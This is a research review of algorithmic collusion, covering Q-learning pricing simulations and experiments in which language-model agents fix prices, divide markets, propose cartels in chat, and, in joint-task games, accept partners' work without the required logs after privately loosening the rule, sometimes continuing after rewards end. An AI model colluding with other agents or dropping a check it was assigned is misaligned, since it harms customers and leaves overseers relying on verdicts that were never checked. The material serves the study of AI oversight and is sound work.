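In an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), Q-learning firms that chose how much to produce restricted output even more when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Those firms could not have been deterring each other with future punishments, so something else must have been keeping output low.

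### High prices from failed learning

This can happen in the pricing game from the first section. Suppose two short-sighted programs each keep one profit estimate per price, 10 for high and 4 for low, which are the profits when both firms charge the same price. The low price's estimate is 4 because the rival happened to be pricing low whenever the program tried it. Both programs now price high because that price has the higher estimate.

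If firm A alone tries a low price, it earns 18, but with a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the low price rises only to 5.4. That estimate passes 10 only after six such experiments, and experiments become rarer over time. A hasn't learned how much it would gain by undercutting, and neither program is punishing the other.

A different learning rule can correct this mistake. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) recounts a result by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes. They had short-sighted programs update their estimates for every price after every round, using the profit each price would have earned, and prices fell to the competitive level. In the example, A would use a profit of 18 to update its estimate for the low price in every round in which B prices high, so the estimate would pass 10 after six ordinary rounds. Undercutting would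 then keep looking better, because a low price earns A more whatever B does. To use this rule, a firm needs to know enough about demand to work out what it would have sold at other prices.

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin similarly attribute high prices to how the programs explore. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe a related process they call spontaneous coupling, in which two programs that learn at the same time develop correlated errors in their estimates, and these errors keep prices high without any punishment. Their programs receive no record of past prices, so hiding that record from a system that is still learning is not enough to make it compete.

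In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answered Asker, Fershtman and Pakes by distinguishing genuine from spurious collusion. They say the disputed programs explore mechanically, whereas their own experiment at random. One mechanical method starts with too high an estimate of what each price will earn, so the program tries a price, gets less than it estimated, and moves on to the next. They maintain that programs that explore at random do learn collusive strategies, citing how the programs respond to forced price cuts and the effect of giving future profits more weight.

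den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, question whether the forced-cut test can establish this. A drop in price followed by a recovery can come from strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishments, so a conclusive test would have to check every possible deviation. They did this for two prices, but with 15 prices there are far too many strategies to list. They also argue that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

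The timescale objection may not hold for more advanced algorithms. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that such algorithms reached collusive strategies that were best responses to each other much faster than Calvano's programs did, though only in some runs.

### The most profitable way to cheat

A computer can check every deviation without listing them. Once a program's table is frozen, its rival faces an ordinary problem with 225 states and a predictable environment, which the computer can solve exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for 1,024 pairs of programs that they had trained for two million rounds each in Calvano's market.

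They first repeated the forced price cut and found the same pattern. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. However, the best plan against the frozen rival earned on average 17.5% more than the program's learned behaviour, and both programs were already doing as well as they could in only one pair. Training to Calvano's stricter stopping rule reduced the possible improvement to 10.4%, although they tried this with only five pairs.

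These figures seem to contradict the 0.2% loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation covered a single changed move, after which the program returned to its learned behaviour. A longer plan can exploit the rival's reactions over many rounds. The programs never tried such plans during training, so they never learned that cheating could be profitable.

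Other tests also cast doubt on the punishment account:

- When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival cut its own price in 94% of pairs, from an average of about 1.78 to 1.51. Epivent and Lambin had found the same response earlier.
- In 89% of pairs, the two frozen tables led back to the same price or cycle from all 225 states. Prices would have recovered after any disturbance, so the recovery doesn't show that the programs had a special response to cheating.
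- The programs also played against an opponent that used grim trigger and started with a high price. Within four rounds 77% of them had undercut it, and they never got the high prices back.

The first of these results is less damaging than it looks, because a collusive strategy may punish any departure from the expected price. The 17.5% figure matters more, because punishment is supposed to make cheating unprofitable. These programs seem to deter a simple undercut but not a well-planned one. Buyers pay the same high prices in either case, but a firm could break up the arrangement by using a program that plans better.

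### Simulated traders

Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can occur in financial markets within days or hours, which makes slow learning less of an obstacle. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulates Q-learning traders that know what an asset is worth. Such a trader can buy when the asset is priced below its worth, but its orders push up the price it pays. The traders therefore earn more as a group if each trades less on its information than it would under competition.

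The traders see past prices but not each other's orders. They can still collude with a price trigger, a rule under which they go back to trading aggressively if the price strays too far from the level they expect. This works only if the price roughly reveals what the others are doing and each trader's orders don't move it so much that the extra profit disappears. Dou and colleagues prove that both conditions can hold only when prices are inefficient and there is little noise trading, meaning orders unrelated to the asset's value. In simulated markets of this kind, the programs learned to respond to large price deviations by trading aggressively, which reduced everyone's profits.

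In the other markets the programs could not learn price triggers, but they still earned more than they would have under competition. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning. Suppose aggressive trading earns either 30 or −10, with equal probability, and cautious trading always earns 9. Aggressive trading is better, earning 10 on average. If a short-sighted program starts with the correct estimate of 10 and loses 10 on its first attempt, a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 8. The program then switches to cautious trading, so it gets no more evidence that could correct the estimate. If the first attempt succeeds instead, the program continues trading aggressively until a run of losses eventually pushes the estimate below 9.

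As long as the traders use similarly simple algorithms, they can all become too cautious in this way, and they all benefit. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the price trigger "artificial intelligence". Noise prevents the price trigger but encourages excessive caution, so adding noise to a market does not reliably prevent collusive profits.

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) reaches a stronger conclusion about gradient ascent, a method that repeatedly adjusts a strategy in the direction that most increases its expected reward. In the paper's model, a market maker chooses how strongly trades move the price, and a market taker chooses how much to buy or sell. Each tries to maximise the immediate increase in its wealth (its cash plus the current value of its holdings).

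Suppose the taker buys with probability φ and sells otherwise, and that a purchase raises the price by a fraction u while a sale lowers it by a fraction d. In the long run the price outgrows that of a market in which trades have no effect if

φ log(1 + u) + (1 − φ) log(1 − d) > 0

For example, if purchases and sales are equally likely, u is 10% and d is 5%, the price typically rises about 2.2% a round relative to that benchmark. Foscari and colleagues define collusion as unlimited growth of this kind and report that gradient ascent always leads to it.

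The result depends on both players owning the asset. Each player's expected gain equals its holdings multiplied by the expected change in price, so both gain if the price rises, and neither needs to threaten the other. Nobody in the model loses, and total wealth, which Foscari and colleagues use as their measure of social welfare, is highest when the players collude. The result would be collusion in the sense used here only if it harmed someone outside the model, such as a later buyer. It is better evidence that simple learners can discover a shared interest than that they can overcome conflicting interests.

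### Meeting a new rival

A program that has learned a general strategy for colluding should be able to use it with new partners. Calvano and colleagues tested this by putting programs from different sessions together and letting them continue to learn without further random experiments. The average profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the programs adapted. Adapting took less than a tenth of the original training time, and profits ended somewhat lower than before.

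Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also stopped the programs from learning after training. They argue that this is more realistic because firms will usually train a pricing program before deploying it. Their market was similar but had 20 prices. When they paired frozen programs from training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the programs charged roughly competitive prices, and prices did not recover with more rounds. The programs had overfitted, meaning they had learned details of one partner's behaviour that did not apply to others.

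Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on a larger scale, with 2,000 random pairings. Their collusion index, which uses the profit gain formula with prices in place of profits, averaged 0.669 for the original pairs and 0.134 for the new ones. This corresponds to a fall in price from about 1.78 to 1.53. Programs did no better with a new partner whose original pair had settled on the same price as theirs, so the coordination was specific to the original pair.

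This is good evidence for Drexler's claim that collusion is harder for systems with different histories, at least when they no longer learn. A developer could train a writer and a reviewer in separate runs and freeze both before they interact. The protection would be weaker if the two kept learning from their work together, since Calvano's programs took far less time to coordinate again than they had at first.

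But restricting what the programs see can make collusion more robust. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained programs that could see only their own last price. In some settings, these programs kept colluding when paired with partners from other training runs, because they had to learn simpler patterns that did not depend on one partner. Firms might therefore be able to collude by agreeing on how to design their programs, even if they train them separately. Eschenbaum and colleagues think competition authorities should watch for such coordination.

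Differences between algorithms may not prevent collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports evidence that collusion can increase when firms use unequal pricing technology.

### Design changes that lowered prices

Besides the rule that updates every price's estimate, several other changes to the market or the algorithms reduced prices or profits in these simulations. The first three rows of the table use the price-based collusion index, and the next two use the profit gain.

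| Change | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 possible prices instead of 15 | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 100 possible prices | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 200 possible prices | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 100 possible prices | Calvano and colleagues | 85% | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Calvano and colleagues | 85% | under 60% |

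The effect of a finer price grid probably comes mostly from incomplete training. With 200 prices, a table has eight million entries, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained for only two million rounds, so most entries never changed. In Calvano's setup, the initial estimates are calculated as if the rival priced at random. The best single price against such a rival is about 1.58, which gives a collusion index of 0.23. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the same initial estimates, their programs on the finest grid were charging what they would have charged with no training. Calvano and colleagues let programs learn until their behaviour stabilised and found that a finer grid had a much smaller effect. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, studied sellers that take turns setting prices and found collusive equilibria when there were few possible prices. With more possible prices,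 the sellers increasingly settled into cycles, but prices remained above the competitive level.

Random entry and exit by one firm disrupted collusion more than any other market condition that Calvano and colleagues tried. The firm stayed in the market for an average of 1,000 or 10,000 rounds, and price cuts became profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Profits were still far above the competitive level.

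Changing the timing of price updates may be more effective. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) studies Q-learners that have no record of past prices and never stop experimenting. Collusion was lower when they experimented more and when their price updates were less synchronised. With no synchrony, prices were close to the competitive level. This fits the idea of spontaneous coupling, because programs that rarely update prices at the same time have fewer chances to develop the same errors. It also gives some support to Drexler's suggestion of denying systems a shared clock.

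Programs may still be coordinating when their prices fall. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that Q-learners which also bid for advertising can set prices below the competitive level in some markets. This could happen if they learn to bid less against each other, which would reduce the costs they have to recover from customers.

Another approach is to restrict which learning algorithms firms may use. A price is dominated if another price earns more whatever the rival does, like the high price in the two-price game. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) claims that learners that avoid dominated prices cannot collude, and it uses the same type of market as Calvano and colleagues. A developer could apply this idea to an AI reviewer by scoring several possible reviews of each answer, including ones the reviewer did not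 submit. If reporting a real fault always scores higher than staying silent, the reviewer would not have to discover this through rare experiments.

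## Experiments with language-model agents in markets

Q-learning programs start with no knowledge of their market and take hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on high prices. A language model has learned about competition, demand and price wars from its training text before it sets its first price. Its weights stay fixed while it sells, but it adapts through its context, which can include a record of recent rounds and notes it wrote earlier. It can also send messages to its rivals if the experimenter provides a channel.

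In every experiment described below, the agents received information about earlier rounds, so none of the experiments tests the history-blind systems that Drexler recommends. They show how frozen models behave when they have access to history, as agents deployed by companies usually do.

### Two sellers running GPT-4

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tests language models in the two-firm market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learners. The competitive price in that market is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.92.

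The researchers chose OpenAI's GPT-4 after a trial with only one seller. GPT-4 found the most profitable price in all three of its runs, while four other models never did. One of the four, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its three runs.

Each run with two sellers lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its next prompt contained up to 100 rounds of this data, along with the plans and insights the agent had written for itself. Both agents used the same model. They could not exchange messages, and nobody told them that their rival was an AI system.

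Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, P1 and P2, and did 21 runs with each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. P1 also included the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 encouraged riskier experiments, with a reminder that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales.

Over the last 50 rounds, prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. The P2 sellers charged 1.69 on average. Their profit gain (0% under competition, 100% under perfect collusion) was about 55%. The P1 sellers charged more, sometimes more than a monopolist would, and their combined profits were close to the maximum. Prices also stayed high when Fish and colleagues made demand fluctuate, gave one firm a better product, or gave each firm a different prompt.

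In February 2026 they repeated the P1 experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%. GPT-5.2 colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but it still did not compete.

### Fear of price wars

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from P1 runs.

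A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers tested whether the sentences in an agent's plan affect prices. They restored each run to a point in rounds 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. The new prices were 0.039 higher on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Erasing the insights cannot explain changes in opposite directions, so the content of the plan must have mattered.

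This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise a price, but it doesn't show that this concern caused most of the result. The effect is small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, though it covers only one round. The inserted sentences raised prices more in P2 runs (0.058) than in P1 runs (0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the P1 agents were already avoiding price wars, even though they rarely wrote about them.

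The agents may also have overestimated how much their rivals would retaliate. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. In P1 runs, a seller responded to a 10-cent cut by its rival with a cut of about 1 cent, and about half of that cut remained a round later. The response in P2 runs was about a fifth as large. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

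If these averages are right, the punishment was too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose two P1 sellers charge the monopoly price, each earning about 0.34 a round, and one cuts its price by 10 cents for a single round. That seller gains about 0.043. The estimates imply that the rival would then lower its later prices by about 2 cents in total, which would cost the first seller only about 0.010. A large, deliberate cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price movements behind these averages. But the estimates suggest that prices stayed high mainly because the agents were reluctant to cut them, and that a bolder rival could have profited by undercutting them.

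### Four sellers and mixed models

If collusion depends on how a particular model behaves, using different models might prevent it. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested this with four sellers and the cheapest models from four companies: Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and DeepSeek. Lee set each model to reason as little as possible. The agents could not send messages, but they saw all four prices for the last 20 rounds and kept short notes.

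With four firms in this market, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table covers the last 50 rounds, and a run counts as settled if at most five of those rounds included a price change.

| Models used by the four sellers | Profit gain | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
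| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The figure for four GPT sellers is negative because in 14 of the 20 runs their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost many of their customers, not because they competed. Prices were also too high in four of the Gemini runs, where all the sellers opened at 3.00, stayed there, and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. Customers paid too much, but the sellers didn't benefit, so these runs look more like shared mistakes than successful collusion.

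Opening prices explain much of the difference between models. Gemini agents always started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50. Both adjusted their prices during the first 30 rounds and rarely changed them afterward. In those later rounds, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the round after being undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. Yet when three sellers charge the monopoly price, the fourth can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50. As with GPT-4, the high prices seem to have lasted because the sellers stopped looking for profitable cuts.

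These results only partly support Drexler's preference for diversity. The average profit gain was 31% across all mixed markets and 40% across all same-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one model of each kind was much more competitive than the average same-model market. It was the only mixture that differed reliably after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, and it did so on only one of two statistical tests. Replacing two DeepSeek sellers with Gemini sellers raised the profit gain from 24% to 73%, so adding a different company's model can make a market less competitive. Developers who combine models to prevent collusion would need to test the combination they plan to use.

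In the mixed markets, the model that kept prices up usually earned less than the one that undercut it slightly. DeepSeek sellers charged about 6 cents less than the Gemini sellers they were paired with, and their average profit gain was 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. An investigator who assumed the most profitable seller had caused the high prices would blame the wrong firm.

Lee used four sellers in every market, so the experiment does not show how the number of sellers affects collusion. It does show that having four sellers is not enough to prevent it. Four Claude sellers had a higher profit gain (79%) than four of Calvano's Q-learners (56%), but the two kinds of agent differ in so many ways that this is weak evidence on whether language models are better at colluding in larger groups.

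The agents' notes were a poor guide to their prices. DeepSeek agents mentioned collusion in 34% of their notes and price wars in 53%, more than any other model, but a market of four DeepSeek sellers had the lowest average price of the same-model markets. If fear of price wars were enough to keep prices high, that market should have had high prices. DeepSeek agents may have written about price wars because they were often in them.

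### Sellers that can send messages

Explicit collusion is much easier to identify. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers, all language-model agents, traded over eight rounds. Each seller submitted an asking price and each buyer a bid, without seeing the others' current offers. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their offers, so a seller that asked 70 and a buyer that bid 93 would trade at 81.50. The agents could see past trades and message each other, but their instructions did not suggest topics or require them to write. At least some of the games mixed models from different companies.

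Sellers used the messages to propose minimum prices, ask others not to undercut them, and take turns winning the best trades. One agent running Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored how illegal each agent's conduct was, from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of 7 or more varied widely among the 13 models. It was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek R1, 51% for o3 itself, 36% for Claude Opus 4 and 19% for Grok 3.

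These percentages probably overstate how often the agents acted as a cartel. The judge could give a high score for repeated proposals, and *Colosseum* found that agents often plan collusion in writing without acting on it. The post doesn't compare prices with and without the chat, so it is unclear how much buyers lost. The post does show that models from many companies will propose price-fixing without anyone suggesting it.

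Blocking messages between sellers did not stop agents from making deals. In one such game, a Claude Opus 4 seller and a buyer agreed to ask 40 and bid 64, respectively, to trade at 52, and they repeated this six times. The judge gave the seller 9 out of 10, which seems harsh, since buyers and sellers agree on prices in most markets. Any harm would have fallen on the traders they shut out. But the example supports Drexler's advice to limit communication between all components, because agents that cannot reach one partner may find another.

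### Dividing a market between two firms

Two firms can also collude by each leaving part of the market to the other. Economists often study this with Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to produce. A firm that produces more sells more but lowers the price that every firm receives. In equilibrium, each firm's output is the most profitable given what the others produce.

Consider two firms that can both make two goods, A and B. If total output of a good is Q, its price is

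P = 100 − Q/2

Firm 1 can make good A for 40 a unit and good B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse. For good A, firm 1's most profitable output is 60 − q₂/2, where q₂ is firm 2's output, and firm 2's is 50 − q₁/2, where q₁ is firm 1's output. Solving these together gives outputs of about 46.7 for firm 1 and 26.7 for firm 2, at a price of 63.3. The outputs are reversed for good B, so each firm earns about 1,444 a round across both goods. If the firms divide the market and each makes only its cheaper good, each produces 60 units and earns 1,800, while customers pay a higher price of 70.

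*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in this market by Lin and colleagues (2024), who used agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The agents could not send messages, but they kept notes and saw a record of both firms' outputs and profits. They played for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. With costs like those above, the firms divided the market in all ten runs that Lin and colleagues reported.

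However, the firms often produced too much to benefit from this. Typically, the cheaper producer of a good made about 80 units and the other made about 5. By the formula above, those 85 units would sell at 57.5, less than the competitive price of 63.3. Each firm would earn about 1,438, slightly less than by competing. Customers would gain from such a split, so specialisation alone does not prove collusion in the sense used here.

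### Written rules and fines

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same market to test whether rules could prevent firms from dividing it. Their agents also kept notes, saw the last 30 rounds and had no way to send messages. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with both firms running the same model in half of the runs and different models in the other half. There were 90 runs under each of three conditions:

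- With no rules, the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- With written rules, each prompt also contained a text forbidding collusion and market division, but breaking the rules had no consequences.
- With enforced public rules, an ordinary program checked the firms' outputs for signs of coordination. It could issue warnings, fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it. Each prompt included a notice of the firm's current status and how to avoid further penalties.

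Each run received a score from 0 to 4 based on how much the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each good, compared with the competitive equilibrium. A score of 4 meant severe collusion.

| | No rules | Written rules | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a score of 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

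Enforcement reduced the average score by 1.28 points compared with no rules, or about 1.28 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. The score fell for every model and every pair of models. Written rules made little difference on average, and their effect varied by model. With written rules, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok-4 Fast firms but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT-5 Mini firms, though each average comes from only 15 runs.

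Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simple condition for penalties to work. If p is the probability of a penalty, S is its expected cost and Δπ is the gain from colluding for a round, a firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ

In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. A 35% fine on a profit of 1,800 costs a firm 630, so a 57% risk of being fined is about enough to deter it. In practice the agents often broke the rules anyway. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs.

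The experiment shows that fines changed the agents' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the fines prevented collusion. The program penalised specialisation and dominance, which also determined the score, so agents that found another way to restrict competition might have escaped both the fines and the score. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

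The profits also raise doubts about how much successful collusion there was to prevent. Two competing firms would together earn 2,889 a round, so they would take about 28 rounds to earn 79,829. The 30-round record in the prompts suggests that the runs lasted longer. If so, even the firms without rules earned less on average than they would have by competing, perhaps because they overproduced as Lin's agents did.

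Mixing models did not help here either. Without rules, the average score was about 3.2 for firms using different models and 3.0 for firms using the same model.

### Whether "maximise profit" invites collusion

The agents in all of these experiments were told to pursue profit, which may explain some of their behavior. In the LessWrong auctions, each agent's instructions also described it as an "execution algorithm" and placed broader strategy and risk checks outside its role. An agent might infer that someone else was responsible for legal concerns. The results therefore don't show that models would fix prices for an employer who had clearly told them to obey competition law.

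The goal is realistic, though, because most firms want profit. It doesn't determine the outcome either. Lee gave every agent the same instructions, yet the profit gain in same-model markets ranged from −15% to 79%. The profit goal also didn't require the GPT-4 sellers to avoid undercutting, since a seller that cut its price might have earned more.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the goal it sets. Fish and colleagues ran an auction in which two agents repeatedly bid for an item worth the same amount to both. Agents told in their prompt that lower bids mean higher profits when they win earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value, while agents told that higher bids win more often earned only 0.6%. Both statements are true, and neither mentions the other bidder.

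It is hard to predict which changes will help. As in the pricing game, sellers that care less about the future should find it harder to collude, so Fish and colleagues modified the P2 prompt to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the original 1.689, and the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the agents pay more attention to it.

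A business that wants to avoid collusion would therefore have to test its pricing agent against simulated rivals, because asking the agent is not enough. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not.

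## Experiments with language-model agents on joint tasks

Agents on a joint task work for the same people, whereas sellers in a market are supposed to compete. Joint tasks are therefore closer to the arrangements that Drexler and his critics argue about, especially when one agent has to approve another's work. Researchers can also save the state of a pair of agents at the moment they start to collude and replay what follows under different conditions, which is impossible with a human cartel.

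### A rule that the agents cannot follow

Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang designed a game of this kind for *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, describe the game and reanalyse its published records. Two agents running the same model play ten episodes, and each episode has four steps:

1. Each agent does its own task with software tools, such as deciding whether a piece of code has a bug. A raw log records every tool call.
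2. The agents exchange messages for five rounds, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.
4. Each agent learns its reward and whether the two verdicts were right, then writes a private reflection. All of this stays in its memory.

An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete raw log. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but five messages can carry only about 1,000. The complete log therefore never arrives, so under this rule the agent can only reject.

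An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work is right, and another 10 if its partner's verdict on the agent's work is right. The reward favours accepting because the work is usually correct. An agent that follows the rule and rejects the work therefore usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

An episode counts as collusive if both agents accept without the log. Across ten models, 93.6% of runs contained at least one such episode. When Luo and colleagues ran the game themselves with Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode. Pairs first colluded between the second and sixth episodes, and usually continued until the end.

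The agents' private reflections show how this happens. In the published records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. After an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a reflection, it accepted on its next verdict in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other reflections. The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.6 (97.2% and 0%).

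Some pairs instead agree openly to collude. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) classified how collusion began in 45 pairs across three models. Nine pairs had agreed in their messages to accept each other's work. One agent running Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36 pairs, collusion was tacit. It began without an agreement, after an agent had privately relaxed the rule, although the agents could send messages.

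### What the scores reward

A payoff table shows how this game differs from the pricing game. Suppose each agent's work is correct with probability 0.87, about the rate for Qwen3.6-27B. Accepting the partner's work without the log then earns an average of 8.7 points for the verdict, and rejecting it earns 1.3. The partner's score changes by the same amount, because the partner also gains when the verdict on its work is right.

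| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 17.4, 17.4 | 10, 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10, 10 | 2.6, 2.6 |

Each agent scores 7.4 more by accepting, whatever its partner does. Neither agent gains by defecting, whereas a colluding seller could earn more by undercutting its partner. The agents therefore need no threats and little planning to collude, as long as both put their scores ahead of the rule.

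A developer could try to correct this by penalising agents that accept faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculate how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose a right verdict scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting without the log still earns more whenever

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p)

The penalty has to exceed about 11 when p = 0.87, 36 when p = 0.95 and 196 when p = 0.99. The better the agents are at their tasks, the more this kind of score favours approving work without checking it.

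Whether more capable models actually collude more is less clear. The table covers ten runs for each of the ten models.

| Model | Tasks solved | Collusive episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.5% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 79% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.5% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 72% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88.5% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.0% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.0% | 41% |
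| GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.0% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.0% | 56% |

The correlation between the two columns is about 0.46, which could easily be due to chance with only ten models. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved similar shares of their tasks, yet one colluded in 14% of episodes and the other in 85%. How strictly a model follows an inconvenient rule seems to matter at least as much as how well it does the tasks.

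### Collusion or a reasonable workaround

It seems harsh to call this collusion when the rule is unworkable. An agent that obeys it rejects good work in almost every episode and has no tool for reporting the problem to a person. Many human employees in this position would accept a clear summary. Cahyono calls the initial change a reasonable adaptation.

The agents' behaviour in other situations also suggests that they were not trying to deceive anyone. Cahyono tested colluding agents running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna by having an auditor ask whether the complete log had arrived. The partner would lose 10 points if the agent truthfully answered no. The agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but they told the auditor the truth all 60 times. They also rejected work in 25 of 27 cases when the partner admitted it might be wrong and asked for a favour.

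Still, the instructions clearly require the agents to comply with the rule while maximising their reward, so the rule comes first. The agents raise their scores by breaking it, and whoever relies on their verdicts loses the check they asked for. That is collusion in the sense used here, which requires neither secrecy nor bad intent. It also does some harm, because 10.5% of the verdicts by Luo and colleagues' untrained agents accepted incorrect work, all of which the rule would have blocked.

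The impossible rule doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. In a version of the game where agents could send the complete log, Qwen3.6 agents still accepted without it in 47.5% of verdicts, or 35% if one ignores differences in spaces and punctuation. Some of them may have seen most of the log, but the rule required all of it.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will stop carrying out a check when the scoring discourages it. It is weaker evidence on whether they would work together to hide something they knew to be harmful. A developer could avoid the problem by adding a third verdict, "unable to verify", that passes the case to a person without lowering the agent's score.

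### Ending the reward

If the score causes the collusion, removing the score might end it. To test this, Cahyono let pairs play until they had colluded twice, then saved their complete history and resumed it under different conditions. This version of the game used only code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models, and most conditions lasted five episodes. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

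| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops with notice | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past messages removed | 0 | 100 | 45 |
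| Reward stops, reflections removed | 66 | 100 | 90 |
| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts removed | 26 | 99 | 100 |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Collusion mostly continued after the reward stopped, even when a notice at the start of each episode announced the change. The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since pairs that had never received one did not collude in any of 450 episodes. One Gemini agent wrote in its reasoning, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted.

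The agents were not just repeating their most common past verdict. Cahyono also took the same histories from before the first joint acceptance, when most past verdicts were rejections, and changed the rule to allow summaries. Of the 90 first verdicts, 88 were acceptances. The agents abandoned their habit of rejecting as soon as the rule allowed summaries, although they had kept up a habit of accepting them while the rule still forbade it.

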